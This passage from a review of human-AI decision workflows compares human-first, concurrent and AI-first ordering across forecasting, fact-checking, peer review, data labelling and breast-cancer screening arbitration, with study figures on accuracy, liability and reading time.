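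The 2006 version gives the details. "Error" is the median gap between forecast and actual sales, as a percentage of actual sales. The last two columns show how often staff were right about whether sales would be above or below the software's forecast.

| | Software's error | Error after adjustment | Right direction, small changes | Right direction, large changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised forecasts | 20.2% | 17.6% | 55% | 74% |
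| Manufacturers, lowered forecasts | 20.7% | 15.7% | 63% | 79% |
| Retailer, raised forecasts | 21.2% | 43.2% | 36% | 61% |
| Retailer, lowered forecasts | 25.0% | 20.9% | 77% | 82% |

The retailer's staff doubled the typical error when they raised a forecast. Both the staff and their software were less accurate than a forecast that simply repeated the previous week's sales. For the manufacturers, raising a forecast helped in the typical case, but the average error rose from 29% to 40%, presumably because some increases were far too large.

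If forecasters anchor on the software's figure, their changes should go in the right direction but not far enough. This was true of 46% of the lowered forecasts, but only a third of the manufacturers' raised forecasts and a sixth of the retailer's. The manufacturers did give the software's figure too much weight in their final forecasts, according to a regression. But Fildes and colleagues attribute much of the damage to optimism, and a sales team that is optimistic about its own promotion would probably be just as optimistic before seeing the software's figure. Having staff forecast first might therefore do little for accuracy here. It would show whether their view differs from the software's by enough to be worth acting on, and a company could then ignore the small differences.

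People find it hard to leave a forecast alone. Fildes and colleagues cite an experiment by Lim and O'Connor (1995) in which participants kept adjusting statistical forecasts even though the screen showed that their changes reduced accuracy and cost them money.

### Forecasting with a language model

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) gave 991 people six forecasting questions and one of three assistants. One assistant gave advice in the style of *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding forecasting record. Another was designed to be overconfident and to ignore base rates (how often similar events happen). The control group had a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions.

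Both forecasting assistants, surprisingly even the bad one, improved accuracy by between 24% and 28% over the control group. One question had a pronounced outlier effect, and without it the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the bad one by 29%. This analysis was exploratory, so it is only tentative evidence that the quality of the advice mattered. Participants could consult their assistant whenever they liked, so some may have asked at once and others only after settling on a number. The experiment doesn't compare these two orders.

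The models in that experiment are now old. In October 2025, superforecasters still outperformed every language model on the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench, which scores people and AI systems on the same questions, but the best models outperformed the general public. Based on the trend, the institute projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026. If that projection is roughly right, the best systems are now about as good as the best human forecasters and clearly better than most people.

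How much a provisional forecast can add therefore depends on who makes it. Under the weighting formula given earlier, a superforecaster's estimate could deserve about as much weight as the AI's, and most people's much less. Private knowledge can change this. A planner who knows that a large customer is about to leave can add useful information even if the software's forecasts are usually better.

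Tournament organisers who average many forecasts also need ones that people made before consulting an AI, to avoid counting its opinion many times over.

### Four kinds of content review

Fact-checkers decide whether a claim is true, so researchers can score their answers. Moderators decide whether a post breaks a platform's rules, which leaves more room for disagreement. They often see a post only because an AI has flagged it, so they know the AI's assessment before they start. Data labellers sort text or images into categories to train or test AI systems. Peer reviewers assess scientific papers, for which there is no answer key.

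The experiments below cover fact-checking, peer review and labelling. Each randomised some aspect of the AI's help, but none randomised whether that help came before or after people made their own judgment. Moderation is probably more like labelling than fact-checking, because moderators have to interpret a rule rather than look up an answer. A platform could easily test the effect of order by taking a random half of flagged posts and hiding the AI's reason for flagging them until the moderator has decided.

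### Fact-checkers who see the AI's estimate

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) paid online participants to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Agarwal and Moehring also worked on the study of professional radiologists. GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. Participants who were shown this estimate saw it next to the statement (concurrent display). They could also search the web. In the main comparison, 2,000 people each judged eight statements under each of five arrangements. The table shows four of them and the AI alone.

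| Who decides | Right answers |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when it is confident; otherwise people, without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI when it is confident; otherwise people, with its estimate | 74.9% |

People who saw the AI's estimate still did slightly worse than the AI alone. It worked better to divide the statements, with the AI deciding those it rated below about one-third or above about two-thirds and people deciding the rest. Showing people the AI's estimate on the remaining statements made no significant difference. This suggests that, for those statements, it wouldn't matter much whether people saw the estimate before or after judging, since an estimate near 50% gives them little to anchor on or discount.

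Participants put in less effort when they saw the AI's estimate. They consulted outside sources for 63% of statements, compared with 69% when they didn't see it. In an earlier round, they spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 50%. Chen and colleagues' model predicts this drop in effort, but Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the quality of people's own evidence hardly changed overall, although it fell by almost 3 percentage points on statements the AI rated as probably false.

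The larger problem was overconfidence. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. In the researchers' model, correcting people's overconfidence in their own evidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would add only 0.1. The radiologists, by contrast, seemed to judge their own evidence fairly and distrust the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know their own abilities better than amateurs do. If so, a provisional judgment could be riskier for amateurs, who may defend a first answer that deserves little confidence.

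Agarwal and colleagues also argue that collecting human judgments and combining them with the AI's by formula adds little. The best formula they found reached 75.3%, barely above the 74.9% in the table. But it used answers from people who had already seen the AI's estimate, so the human input partly reflected that estimate. Unaided answers correlated only weakly with the AI's (between 0.13 and 0.20 after controlling for whether the statement was true), so they could in principle have added more.

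A second calculation suggests that provisional judgments wouldn't have added much. It estimates people's own evidence from the statements they judged without the AI, and finds that perfect weighing of both sources would score 2.2 points higher than people who saw the AI's estimate, which again comes to about 75%. The calculation rests on a model of how people form beliefs, so a direct test with recorded provisional judgments would still be useful. Participants in such a test might exaggerate if they knew a formula would combine their answer with the AI's. Someone who believes 60% and expects the AI's estimate to be 40% could report 80% to bring the average back to 60%.

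AI has improved a great deal since the 2024 experiment. In an August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol with web access on 5,000 of the statements, and it got 86.4% right. They predict that people who saw its estimates and made every decision themselves would get 83.0% right. If people decided only the 14% of statements on which they are predicted to do better than the AI, and the AI decided the rest, accuracy would rise to 86.7%, 0.3 points above the AI alone. These predictions are based on how people responded to GPT-4o's estimates, and nobody has tested them with the new model. But they suggest that on simple factual claims, an untrained fact-checker can't add much accuracy, whatever order the person and the AI judge in.

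### Feedback on a finished review

The largest live experiment in which people wrote their judgments before seeing AI feedback took place in peer review, though it did not test the order itself. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly chose about half of the 44,831 reviews at ICLR 2025, a major AI conference, for feedback from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system could post private comments pointing out vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Reviewers could ignore the comments or revise their reviews.

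Among reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% changed their review, compared with 9.4% of the control group. Researchers who didn't know which version was which rated the revised reviews as clearer and more informative. Reviewers who chose to revise after feedback added an average of 80 words, but being selected for feedback increased length by only about 14 words per review.

Anchoring was a small risk here because the AI gave no opinion on the paper. It also never saw the reviewer's scores and was told to improve existing points without suggesting new ones. The study therefore provides little evidence about how reviewers would respond to an AI's verdict. The design does suggest a use for human-first order that avoids much of the usual conflict, because a reviewer can fix a vague comment without giving up a conclusion.

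Reviewers who submitted well before the deadline were more likely to revise than those who submitted close to it. They may have been more conscientious, but reviewers also need time to read advice that arrives after they have made a judgment.

Reviewers may also have used AI to write the first version. Thakkar and colleagues cite an estimate that 10.6% of reviewers at the previous year's conference used language models. Even if a time stamp shows that a review came before the official feedback, the reviewer may already have asked a chatbot.

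### Labels that can no longer check the AI

An unaided human answer can be useful even when the AI is more accurate than the person. Developers evaluate a model by comparing its answers with human labels. If the labellers saw the model's answers first, the comparison partly measures how well the model persuaded them.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 online annotators. The annotators read excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston and marked which themes came up, such as vaccine hesitancy or street violence. Some worked without help. Others saw a language model's suggested labels as text, with or without a note that they came from an AI. The rest found the suggestions already highlighted in the form. Each excerpt had five annotators, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

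Annotators followed the suggestions strongly enough to change the distribution of labels significantly. When the researchers scored the same models against these assisted labels, measured performance rose significantly. Annotators felt more confident with the suggestions but did not work faster. In the New York data, they spent 54 seconds per excerpt without help and 66 to 91 seconds with it, though part of the difference may come from an extra question about the quality of the suggestions.

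The annotators failed simple comprehension checks about as often with suggestions as without, so they weren't simply careless. Unaided annotators agreed with one another only to a low or moderate degree on these themes, and when several labels are defensible, it is easy to accept the suggested one. Some accepted suggestions may even have improved the labels by pointing out a theme the annotator had overlooked, but the final labels don't show which suggestions did this and which merely swayed the annotator.

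A made-up example shows how much seeing AI answers first can distort a test. Suppose annotators give a yes-or-no label to 100 excerpts, and model A agrees with their unaided labels on 70. If they see A's answers first and adopt them in half of the 30 disagreements, A's score rises to 85%. Suppose a better model, B, agrees with the unaided labels on 80 excerpts, including 12 of the 15 whose labels changed. Against the new labels, B loses those 12 and gains the other 3, so its score falls to 71%. The worse model now appears 14 points better, only because annotators saw its answers first.

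Agreement between annotators does not reveal this problem, because annotators who all saw the same suggestion will agree more, whether it was right or wrong. Developers often treat agreement as a sign that labels are reliable.

For training data, the harm depends on how good the suggestions are. Accurate suggestions could produce better labels than tired annotators would. But if the suggestions contain systematic mistakes, annotators may approve them, and the next model then learns mistakes that appear to have human approval. For test data, assisted labels are a problem even when most are correct, because the test is meant to find mistakes that the model and its users would otherwise miss.

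In human-first order, annotators record a label, see the model's answer and revise if they want to. The developer tests the model against the first labels and can train on the revised ones. If that takes too long for every item, annotators can label a random sample without suggestions. With 1,000 such items, a developer can measure an agreement rate of around 85% to within about two percentage points.

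Labels that annotators record before seeing a model's answer may still lose some independence over time. Green and Chen's participants changed their unaided predictions after seeing a tool's answers on earlier cases. Similarly, an annotator who has read a model's answers to 500 excerpts may start to label the next one as the model would. Annotators for a test set should therefore be people who haven't worked with that model's suggestions.

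Developers can also contaminate clean labels later, when they correct them. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the official label, and found that 12 of the labels were wrong or ambiguous. Rechecking only such disagreements favours the AI. Suppose a test set has 10 wrong labels and the AI disagrees with 8 of them. A developer who rechecks only the disagreements will fix those 8 but leave the 2 where the AI made the same mistake as the labeller, so the AI's wrong answers on those 2 will still count as correct. Reviewers should also recheck a random sample of the labels that the AI agreed with, and they should not know the AI's answer to any statement they recheck.

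## Resolving disagreement after both judgments are recorded

When a person and an AI record different judgments, someone needs a rule for choosing between them. In most of the human-first workflows described so far, the person sees the AI's answer and decides. That works well only if people switch when the AI is right and keep their own answer when the AI is wrong.

### How often people change a recorded answer

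In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, the eight veterinary radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answers revised only 70 of their 10,560 provisional diagnoses, and only about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. In 47 of the revisions they added a finding that the AI had flagged, and in 18 they dropped one that it hadn't. The researchers found no sign that radiologists revised critical or difficult findings more readily than others.

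The radiologists should have switched to the AI's answer more often, judging by the study's own labels. The AI was right on 94% of findings. The radiologists' final answers were right on 90% and differed from the AI's on 11%. When two readers disagree about whether a finding is present, exactly one is right, so the AI must have been right in about two-thirds of the remaining disagreements.

People are less likely to switch to an AI's answer when they feel sure of their own. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 master's students visual puzzles with one panel of a pattern missing. The students chose an answer, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, saw the AI's answer and could then revise their own. In the 206 trials where the two answers differed, each extra point of confidence multiplied the odds of adopting the AI's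 answer by 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.75), so someone with a 60% chance of switching would have a 47% chance if they were one point more confident. Students adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time at the lowest confidence level and 36% at the highest.

The confidence effect remained after the analysis controlled for whether the student's first answer was right, so it doesn't seem to be justified by confident students being right more often. Average confidence also didn't track accuracy. Working alone, students got 37% of the puzzles right, with an average confidence of 3.7 out of 5. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy to 50% but left their confidence about the same, and an explanation then raised their confidence without improving their accuracy. The confidence analysis was exploratory and the sample was small. Averages also can't show whether each student was more accurate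 on the puzzles they felt surer about.

A rule could take the answer from whichever side is more confident. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested several rules based on confidence, after adjusting both sides' ratings to match their actual accuracy on other questions. On 952 test questions, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer of lay participants was right 49.9% of the time. The best rule reached 69.3%, a gain over GPT-5-mini alone that could easily be due to chance.

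People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a rule that always picked the correct answer when only one was correct would have been about 78% accurate. The rules tested achieved very little of that possible gain because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On questions about detecting deception, its confidence didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones at all. Experts might be right more often where the AI fails, but a rule would still need some way to identify those cases.

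### Four rules for the same disagreements

Suppose 10,000 people attend a screening programme and 60 of them have cancer. A radiologist and an AI read every case independently, each with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. Either one alone finds 48 cancers and raises 497 false alarms.

If a flag from *either* reader is enough for a recall, the programme misses only the cancers that both overlook, which is 20% of 20%, or about 2 of the 60. If *both* must flag a case, it finds 80% of 80%, or 38 cancers. *Arbitration* recalls the cases that both flag and sends the disputed ones, about 960 cases of which only 19 are cancers, to a further reader.

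The table assumes that the arbitrator is as accurate on disputed cases as the first two readers are on all cases. The last two columns show what happens if the readers share more of their errors.

| Rule | Cancers found, independent errors | False alarms, independent errors | Cancers found, shared errors | False alarms, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 48 | 497 | 48 | 497 |
| Either flags | 58 | 969 | 54 | 845 |
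| Both flag | 38 | 25 | 42 | 149 |
| Arbitration | 54 | 72 | 52 | 184 |

The arbitration figures are optimistic because disputed cases tend to be harder. But even a mediocre arbitrator can beat a single reader. Arbitration finds more cancers than one reader if the arbitrator flags more than half of the disputed cancers, and it raises fewer false alarms if the arbitrator clears more than half of the disputed healthy cases.

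Letting the radiologist decide could achieve much less. If the radiologist switches in 5% of disputes regardless of who is right, the programme still finds 48 cancers and raises 497 false alarms. The radiologist finds some cancers by accepting correct AI flags but misses an equal number by withdrawing correct flags of their own.

The best rule depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Compared with one reader, the "either" rule finds about 10 more cancers and raises 472 more false alarms, or roughly 49 for each extra cancer. That may be acceptable if the next step is another scan, but it would be hard to defend if the next step were surgery, where the "both" rule may be better.

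For the shared-error columns, suppose the radiologist and the AI both miss 6 of the 60 cancers instead of 2, and both wrongly flag 149 healthy people instead of 25. Both rules then give results closer to those of a single reader. The number of disputes falls from about 960 to 710, but only because the two readers make the same mistakes more often. Neither reader flags the six cancers, so they never reach an arbitrator, and the 149 healthy people are recalled without anyone questioning it.

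In this example, two readers with independent errors would disagree on a third of the cancers that at least one of them flags, compared with 22% for readers with shared errors. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* reports that in a Norwegian programme with two human readers, one of the two had judged the case negative for 23% of the cancers that screening detected. This is close to the 22% for shared errors, although more sensitive readers with independent errors could produce the same figure. An AI may add more than a second radiologist if it makes different mistakes from the first. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that AI tends to overlook very small lesions without calcium deposits, while radiologists more often miss larger, calcified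 tumours.

The "both" rule can also let the AI veto recalls that radiologists have already agreed on. *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* simulated this for women recalled between 2011 and 2013. Cancelling recalls for the lesions the AI scored lowest would have prevented 30% of the false alarms, but also dismissed about 17 of the 295 cancers that radiologists had caught.

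### Pooling the two probabilities

A formula can settle a dispute without another reader. Suppose 10% of similar patients have a disease, a physician's provisional judgment is 30% and the AI's estimate is 80%. As odds, these are 1:9, 3:7 and 4:1. Both estimates already include the base rate, so the formula divides by it once to avoid counting it twice:

pooled odds = human odds × AI odds / base-rate odds = (3/7 × 4) / (1/9) ≈ 15.4.

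This is a probability of 94%, if the physician's evidence and the AI's are independent given the truth, as in the earlier X-ray calculation.

The formula overstates the probability if the physician had already seen the AI's answer. Suppose they would have said 15% alone but said 30% because of the AI. The formula then counts the AI's evidence twice. Combining the AI's estimate with the physician's original 15% gives pooled odds of about 6.4, or 86%. If the AI's answer caused the whole rise from 10% to 30%, the physician's estimate adds no evidence, and the right figure is the AI's 80%. A hospital that stored only the final 30% couldn't tell whether to use 94%, 86% or 80%.

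The formula also assumes each probability is accurate, but a physician's "30%" may not mean that 30% of such patients have the disease. A hospital would have to check this against past cases.

Yes-or-no answers give a formula much less information than scores do. In the screening example, every disputed case has the same 2% chance of cancer, whichever reader flagged it, because the two readers are equally accurate. If both readers gave scores, the formula could rank the disputed cases, and the arbitrator could concentrate on the most suspicious ones.

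### What arbitrators do with the AI's flags

An arbitrator's accuracy depends on how they treat the AI's flags. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, using past mammograms from 45,602 women at two National Health Service centres. They compared two human readers with one human reader plus Google's AI. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, arbitrated 8,732 cases. One centre sent only disagreements to arbitration, while the other also sent cases that both readers had flagged.

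| | Flagged by at least one reader | After arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Two humans, sensitivity | 55.7% | 48.0% |
| Human and AI, sensitivity | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Two humans, specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% |
| Human and AI, specificity | 88.2% | 96.8% |

The sensitivities are low because of the 39-month follow-up, as in the larger UK evaluation of Google's AI. Before arbitration, the pairing with the AI had a sensitivity almost 10 percentage points higher than that of two humans. After arbitration, the difference was about 1 point. By these percentages, arbitration removed about 3,900 false alarms from the AI pairing but also dismissed 117 women with cancer, or one for every 33 false alarms removed.

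The arbitrators rejected the AI's flags for 93 women with cancer and for 2,307 of the 3,124 flagged women without it. So about 4% of the flags they rejected belonged to women with cancer, most of whom were diagnosed only later.

Many of the 93 dismissals were reasonable. The researchers knew the cancer's location in 84 cases, and in 36 of those the AI had marked only the wrong place. An arbitrator who dismisses a harmless spot has judged it correctly, even if there is a cancer elsewhere in the breast. In 24 cases, however, the AI had marked only the cancer. Arbitrators also had earlier mammograms, which the AI lacked, for about three-quarters of the 93 women. A suspicious area that hasn't changed in three years is less worrying, but in these women the lack of change was misleading.

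The arbitrators could see which opinion came from the AI. This was also true in Stockholm, where a flag raised only by the AI led to a recall much less often than one raised only by a human. Neither study can show whether arbitrators would have treated the same flag differently without knowing its source.

Sossavi and colleagues did randomise whether radiologists knew the source of the first reading, though for second readers rather than arbitrators. Four radiologists reviewed mammograms from 220 women that either an AI or another radiologist had already marked, and were told which for half of the cases. They corrected a first reader's mistake in 19.1% of cases when they knew the source and 13.6% when they didn't. With the first reading's correctness held constant, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reading came from the AI, mainly because the radiologists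 were better at rejecting its false alarms.

The radiologists also dismissed 13 correct flags, all from the AI. They knew the AI was the source in seven of these cases but not in the other six, so bias against flags labelled as AI can't be the whole explanation. The AI raised more false alarms than the human first readers, which may have made the radiologists more willing to dismiss flags. They had no earlier mammograms to consult, and nearly 40% of the women had cancer, so the rates would differ in routine screening.

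In a live programme, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that an AI flagged 1,345 cases for extra arbitration. Senior readers recalled 55 of these women, 11 of whom had cancer. They spent no longer on about 90% of the cases than on a routine reading, and dismissed more than half of them after looking at earlier mammograms. This suggests, as the researchers argue, that readers were willing to override the AI, but only follow-up can show how many of the quick dismissals were right. A stricter threshold would have flagged 896 cases and still caught 10 of the 11 cancers, so a programme can avoid many disputes by adjusting the AI's threshold rather than the arbitration process.

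Arbitrators dismiss correct human flags too. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* examined cancers diagnosed between screenings in a Swiss programme. Radiologists had noticed and discussed abnormalities in 26.1% of these women at the earlier screening, and had investigated about half of them without finding cancer. In the Norwegian programme, women whose cases arbitrators had discussed and dismissed were more likely to develop cancer later than women whom both readers had passed. Warren and colleagues mention earlier follow-up for certain groups as one possible use of the AI, and this extra risk would make women with dismissed cases natural candidates.

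### Comparing reasons instead of verdicts

When an AI reports a nodule and a radiologist reports none, an arbitrator cannot tell from those answers alone why they disagree. The radiologist may have overlooked the spot, or may have examined it and judged it harmless. In a structured comparison, each side would record where it looked, what it found there and which information it used, so that the arbitrator could check the point on which they differ.

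Reasons help most when people can check them. In another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, students answered verbal logic questions with ChatGPT-5's help. The researchers chose questions so that the AI was right on 60%. Students who saw only its answers got 48.5% right, while those who also saw its written explanations got 72.5%. The explanations helped them follow right answers and reject wrong ones, although they still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes. In a similar experiment with visual puzzles, written explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy. Each group had only 20 students. None of them recorded an answer before seeing the AI's, so the results may not apply to people defending an answer they have already given.

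The order in which people see reasons can also affect their judgment. On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, Xu and colleagues showed participants its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Participants' accuracy rose by 17 points when the AI's answer was right, but when it was wrong, accuracy rose by only 5 points, which could be due to chance. Participants tended to favour the first suggestion, even when the second was correct. An organiser who shows an arbitrator a human and an AI explanation should therefore randomise which comes first.

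### What the record means in court

A recorded disagreement may become evidence if the patient sues. Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and his colleagues have studied this by asking members of the public to act as mock jurors and read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed on a CT scan. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the first experiment, with more than 1,300 participants. The second, with 282, appears in the preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*.

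| What the mock jurors read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| No AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |
| **Second experiment (AI found the bleed)** | |
| Radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result | 74.7% |
| Radiologist read it before and again after seeing the AI's result | 52.9% |

Participants judged the radiologist more harshly for rejecting a correct AI flag than for missing the bleed without AI. Most of this penalty disappeared when the radiologist did a first reading before seeing the AI's result, which brought the share close to the 56% for a radiologist who had no AI. The two figures come from different groups of participants.

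We can't tell from the second experiment whether order made the difference. The radiologist who read the scan before seeing the AI's result also read it twice, and jurors may have rewarded the extra care. A third group, reading about a radiologist who read the scan twice, both times with the AI's result in view, would have separated the two explanations. The participants also read only a short summary, heard no lawyers or expert witnesses, and didn't deliberate. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, most malpractice cases settle out of court, so the findings may matter more for what each side expects a jury to do than for actual verdicts.

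A real radiologist would need a log to prove that the first reading came before the AI's result. The same log would also show that the radiologist had rejected a correct warning. A brief recorded reason, such as "unchanged since the last scan", would help a court tell a considered decision from a careless one. The AI's error rates could also influence the court. In the first experiment, when both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, the share of participants who sided with the patient fell from a half to a third when participants learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong.

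Neither experiment tested what may be the most awkward case for human-first order, in which a radiologist records a correct answer, sees a wrong AI result and switches. Bernstein says in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that his group has found AI mistakes leading radiologists into errors they hadn't made alone. A recorded provisional judgment would let the patient's lawyer show that the radiologist had the right answer and gave it up, which nobody could prove without that record.

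Fear of liability can also change which rule radiologists follow. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, says in Penn State's article that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because a wrong disagreement will be held against them, and that patients then face extra tests and anxiety. A radiologist who accepts every AI flag for this reason is following the "either" rule, whatever the hospital's policy is. In the screening example, that would nearly double the false alarms, from 497 to 969.

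## Time, workload and compliance costs

Arbitration takes time only on disputed cases, but having people commit to a judgment before seeing the AI's answer can add time to every case, including the many on which they and the AI agree. The extra time also gives people a reason to rush or skip that first judgment.

### How much time each order takes

Many of the detailed timings come from studies of CT colonography that used software now more than ten years old. In *CT colonography* (2008), Taylor, Charman and colleagues had ten radiologists read the same 25 scans twice, six weeks apart, once in second-reader mode and once with concurrent display. *Computer-Aided Detection for Computed Tomographic Colonography Screening*, by Iussich, Correale and colleagues, compared second-reader mode with a form of AI-first order, in which radiologists checked the software's marks and then looked quickly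 through the rest of the bowel. Two of that paper's authors worked for the software's maker, which helped fund the study.

*CT colonography* (Regge, 2013) compares reading times for the same AI-first procedure and unaided reading. *The CADIMPACT Study* (Neri, 2009) and Health Imaging's *CT colonography CAD can boost sensitivity for hard-to-find polyps* report how much time second-reader mode added to unaided reading. In the table, a plus sign means more time per case, and ranges are 95% confidence intervals unless noted.

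| Study | Comparison | Difference | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human-first order against another order** | | | |
| Everett and colleagues, written cases | 688 s, against 631 s AI-first | +57 s | p = 0.11 |
| The same, without six physicians who broke the procedure | 723 s, against 631 s AI-first | +92 s | p = 0.016 |
| Fogliato and colleagues, dog X-rays | 191 s, against 189 s concurrent | +2 s | about −81 to +85 s, from the standard errors |
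| Taylor and colleagues, colonography | Against concurrent display | +174 s | +114 to +228 s |
| Iussich and colleagues, colonography | 496 s, against 378 s AI-first | +118 s | p < 0.001 |
| **Assisted against unaided reading** | | | |
| Singh and colleagues, lung nodules | Second-reader mode, three studies | +78 s | −58 to +213 s |
| Singh and colleagues, lung nodules | Concurrent display, two studies | −11 s | −499 to +476 s |
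| Neri, colonography | Second-reader mode | +110 s | Standard deviation 92 s |
| Health Imaging, colonography | Second-reader mode | +96 s | Not given |
| Boone and colleagues, colonography novices | Concurrent, 8.9 min against 11.2 | −138 s | 8.3–9.4 and 10.7–11.7 min |
| Boone and colleagues, experienced readers | Concurrent, 8.7 min against 7.9 | +48 s | 8.2–9.3 and 7.4–8.2 min |
| Regge, colonography | AI-first, 239 s against 243 s | −4 s | p = 0.62 |
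| Nair and colleagues, lung scans | Radiographers' marks first, 7.2 min against 9.1 | −114 s | −228 to −6 s across four radiologists |

The human-first order took about one to three minutes longer in three of the four direct comparisons, although the difference among the physicians could be due to chance. Physicians in the AI-first group also finished more cases in their hour, an average of 4.0 compared with 3.4.

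Fogliato and colleagues report two sets of times without making clear which group each belongs to. The set with the larger standard errors is probably from the human-first group, which had fewer readers. If so, the human-first group had a mean of 191 seconds and a median of 139, compared with 189 and 152 for concurrent display, which fits their statement that human-first order took no longer.

The nodule estimates are very uncertain because they rest on few studies. Unaided readings took between 135 and 235 seconds, so an extra 78 seconds would be a large increase. For concurrent display, Singh and colleagues report a difference of zero whichever of the two studies is left out, which can't be right if the two average −11 seconds.

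The saving of almost two minutes in Nair and colleagues' study doesn't include the radiographers' own reading time. The radiologists recorded their times by hand, to the nearest minute, and left some out.

### Where the time goes

In human-first order, a person does a full reading, reviews the AI's output, and then decides whether to reconsider their initial judgment. Nair and colleagues suspect that having to do two rounds made hospitals reluctant to use nodule-detection software.

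Neri reported the first two parts separately. The unaided reading took 5 minutes 48 seconds, and reviewing the marks added 1 minute 50 seconds, or about a third more. In Iussich and colleagues' study, the first reading took 319 seconds and the review added about 177. False marks probably explain much of this review time. The maker had set the software to produce about ten false marks per series of images, and each patient had two series, so there were about twenty per patient. That works out to about nine seconds of review per false mark.

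Regge's results also suggest that the number of marks affects reading time. AI-first reading was faster than unaided reading when the software made 20 marks or fewer (187 seconds against 220), but not overall. A detector with fewer false marks should make the second step of human-first order much shorter, but none of the studies in the table timed a current detector.

The time spent reopening a case is harder to measure because it is part of the review. Fogliato and colleagues compare reopening a case to recovering from an interruption, since radiologists have to stop, reassess and reaffirm diagnoses they have just completed. The second step takes more work when it means going through all the evidence again, as participants had to do in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of AI that detects brief awakenings in sleep recordings. Explanations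 of the AI's output added time both when the AI was available from the start and when it served as a later check, but participants got faster as they got used to the explanations.

### Why some studies find no extra cost

The veterinary experiment could easily have missed a one-minute difference in reading time, because it had only 19 readers and their average times ranged from just over one minute per image to more than six. Readers in the human-first order often spent little time on the AI's estimates and rarely changed an answer. A second step takes almost no time if people ignore it, but then it can't improve their decisions.

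Concurrent display can also slow readers down. Some of the veterinary radiologists complained of searching for findings they eventually decided weren't there, and the experienced readers in Boone and colleagues' study were slower with marks than without. According to Gleeson and colleagues, AI shortens reading time for normal mammograms but slightly lengthens it for abnormal ones. The effect on total reading time therefore depends on the mix of cases, and reader studies with many abnormal images may give a poor estimate for routine screening.

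The physicians in the AI-first group spent some of their time talking to the AI. Of these 27, 24 did more than enter the required text, compared with 29 of the 43 in the human-first group. The other 14 in the human-first group still changed their answers after reading the AI's output, so their short exchanges don't mean they ignored it.

People may feel slowed down even when measured times don't differ. When asked whether the AI made them faster, veterinary radiologists gave an average rating of 4.2 out of 7 under concurrent display and 2.5 in human-first order. They also found the AI useful on 36% of images under concurrent display and 17% in human-first order, though that difference could be due to chance. Readers who see the second step as a waste of time are less likely to follow the procedure carefully.

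### Skipped steps and token answers

Six of the 43 physicians in Everett and colleagues' human-first group (14%) broke the procedure on at least one case, while none of the 27 in the AI-first group did. The groups were small, so the difference could be due to chance, and the 95% confidence interval for the 14% runs from about 5% to 28%. A researcher had demonstrated the steps and was available throughout the session, so physicians would probably break the procedure more often in a busy clinic.

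Everett and colleagues describe two ways that physicians broke the procedure. Neither necessarily showed physicians the AI's answer too early, which would be the most damaging breach. Some physicians pasted only the case into the AI, without their own answers. This spoiled the planned comparison but also kept the AI from anchoring on those answers. Others didn't start a new chat for each case, so the AI could still see the previous patient's case. The AI also left out the required comparison of the two analyses in 10% of human-first cases.

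Removing the six physicians raised the group's average from 688 to 723 seconds, so they must have been faster than their colleagues. The procedure added 57 seconds as physicians followed it, and may add closer to 92 seconds when followed fully. But if the six were fast workers anyway, leaving them out overstates the added time.

A *token answer* satisfies the software without recording a real judgment. The veterinary interface made token answers easy to give, because every finding started at "no" with a likelihood of 0%, and one click revealed the AI's estimates. About three-quarters of the likelihoods stayed at 0%, and the researchers couldn't tell which of these were real judgments.

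The yes-or-no answers are more reassuring. Radiologists in human-first order marked roughly 1,500 findings as present, about 14% of the total, and added at most 52 of those after seeing the AI's estimates, so they had done nearly all of their work by then.

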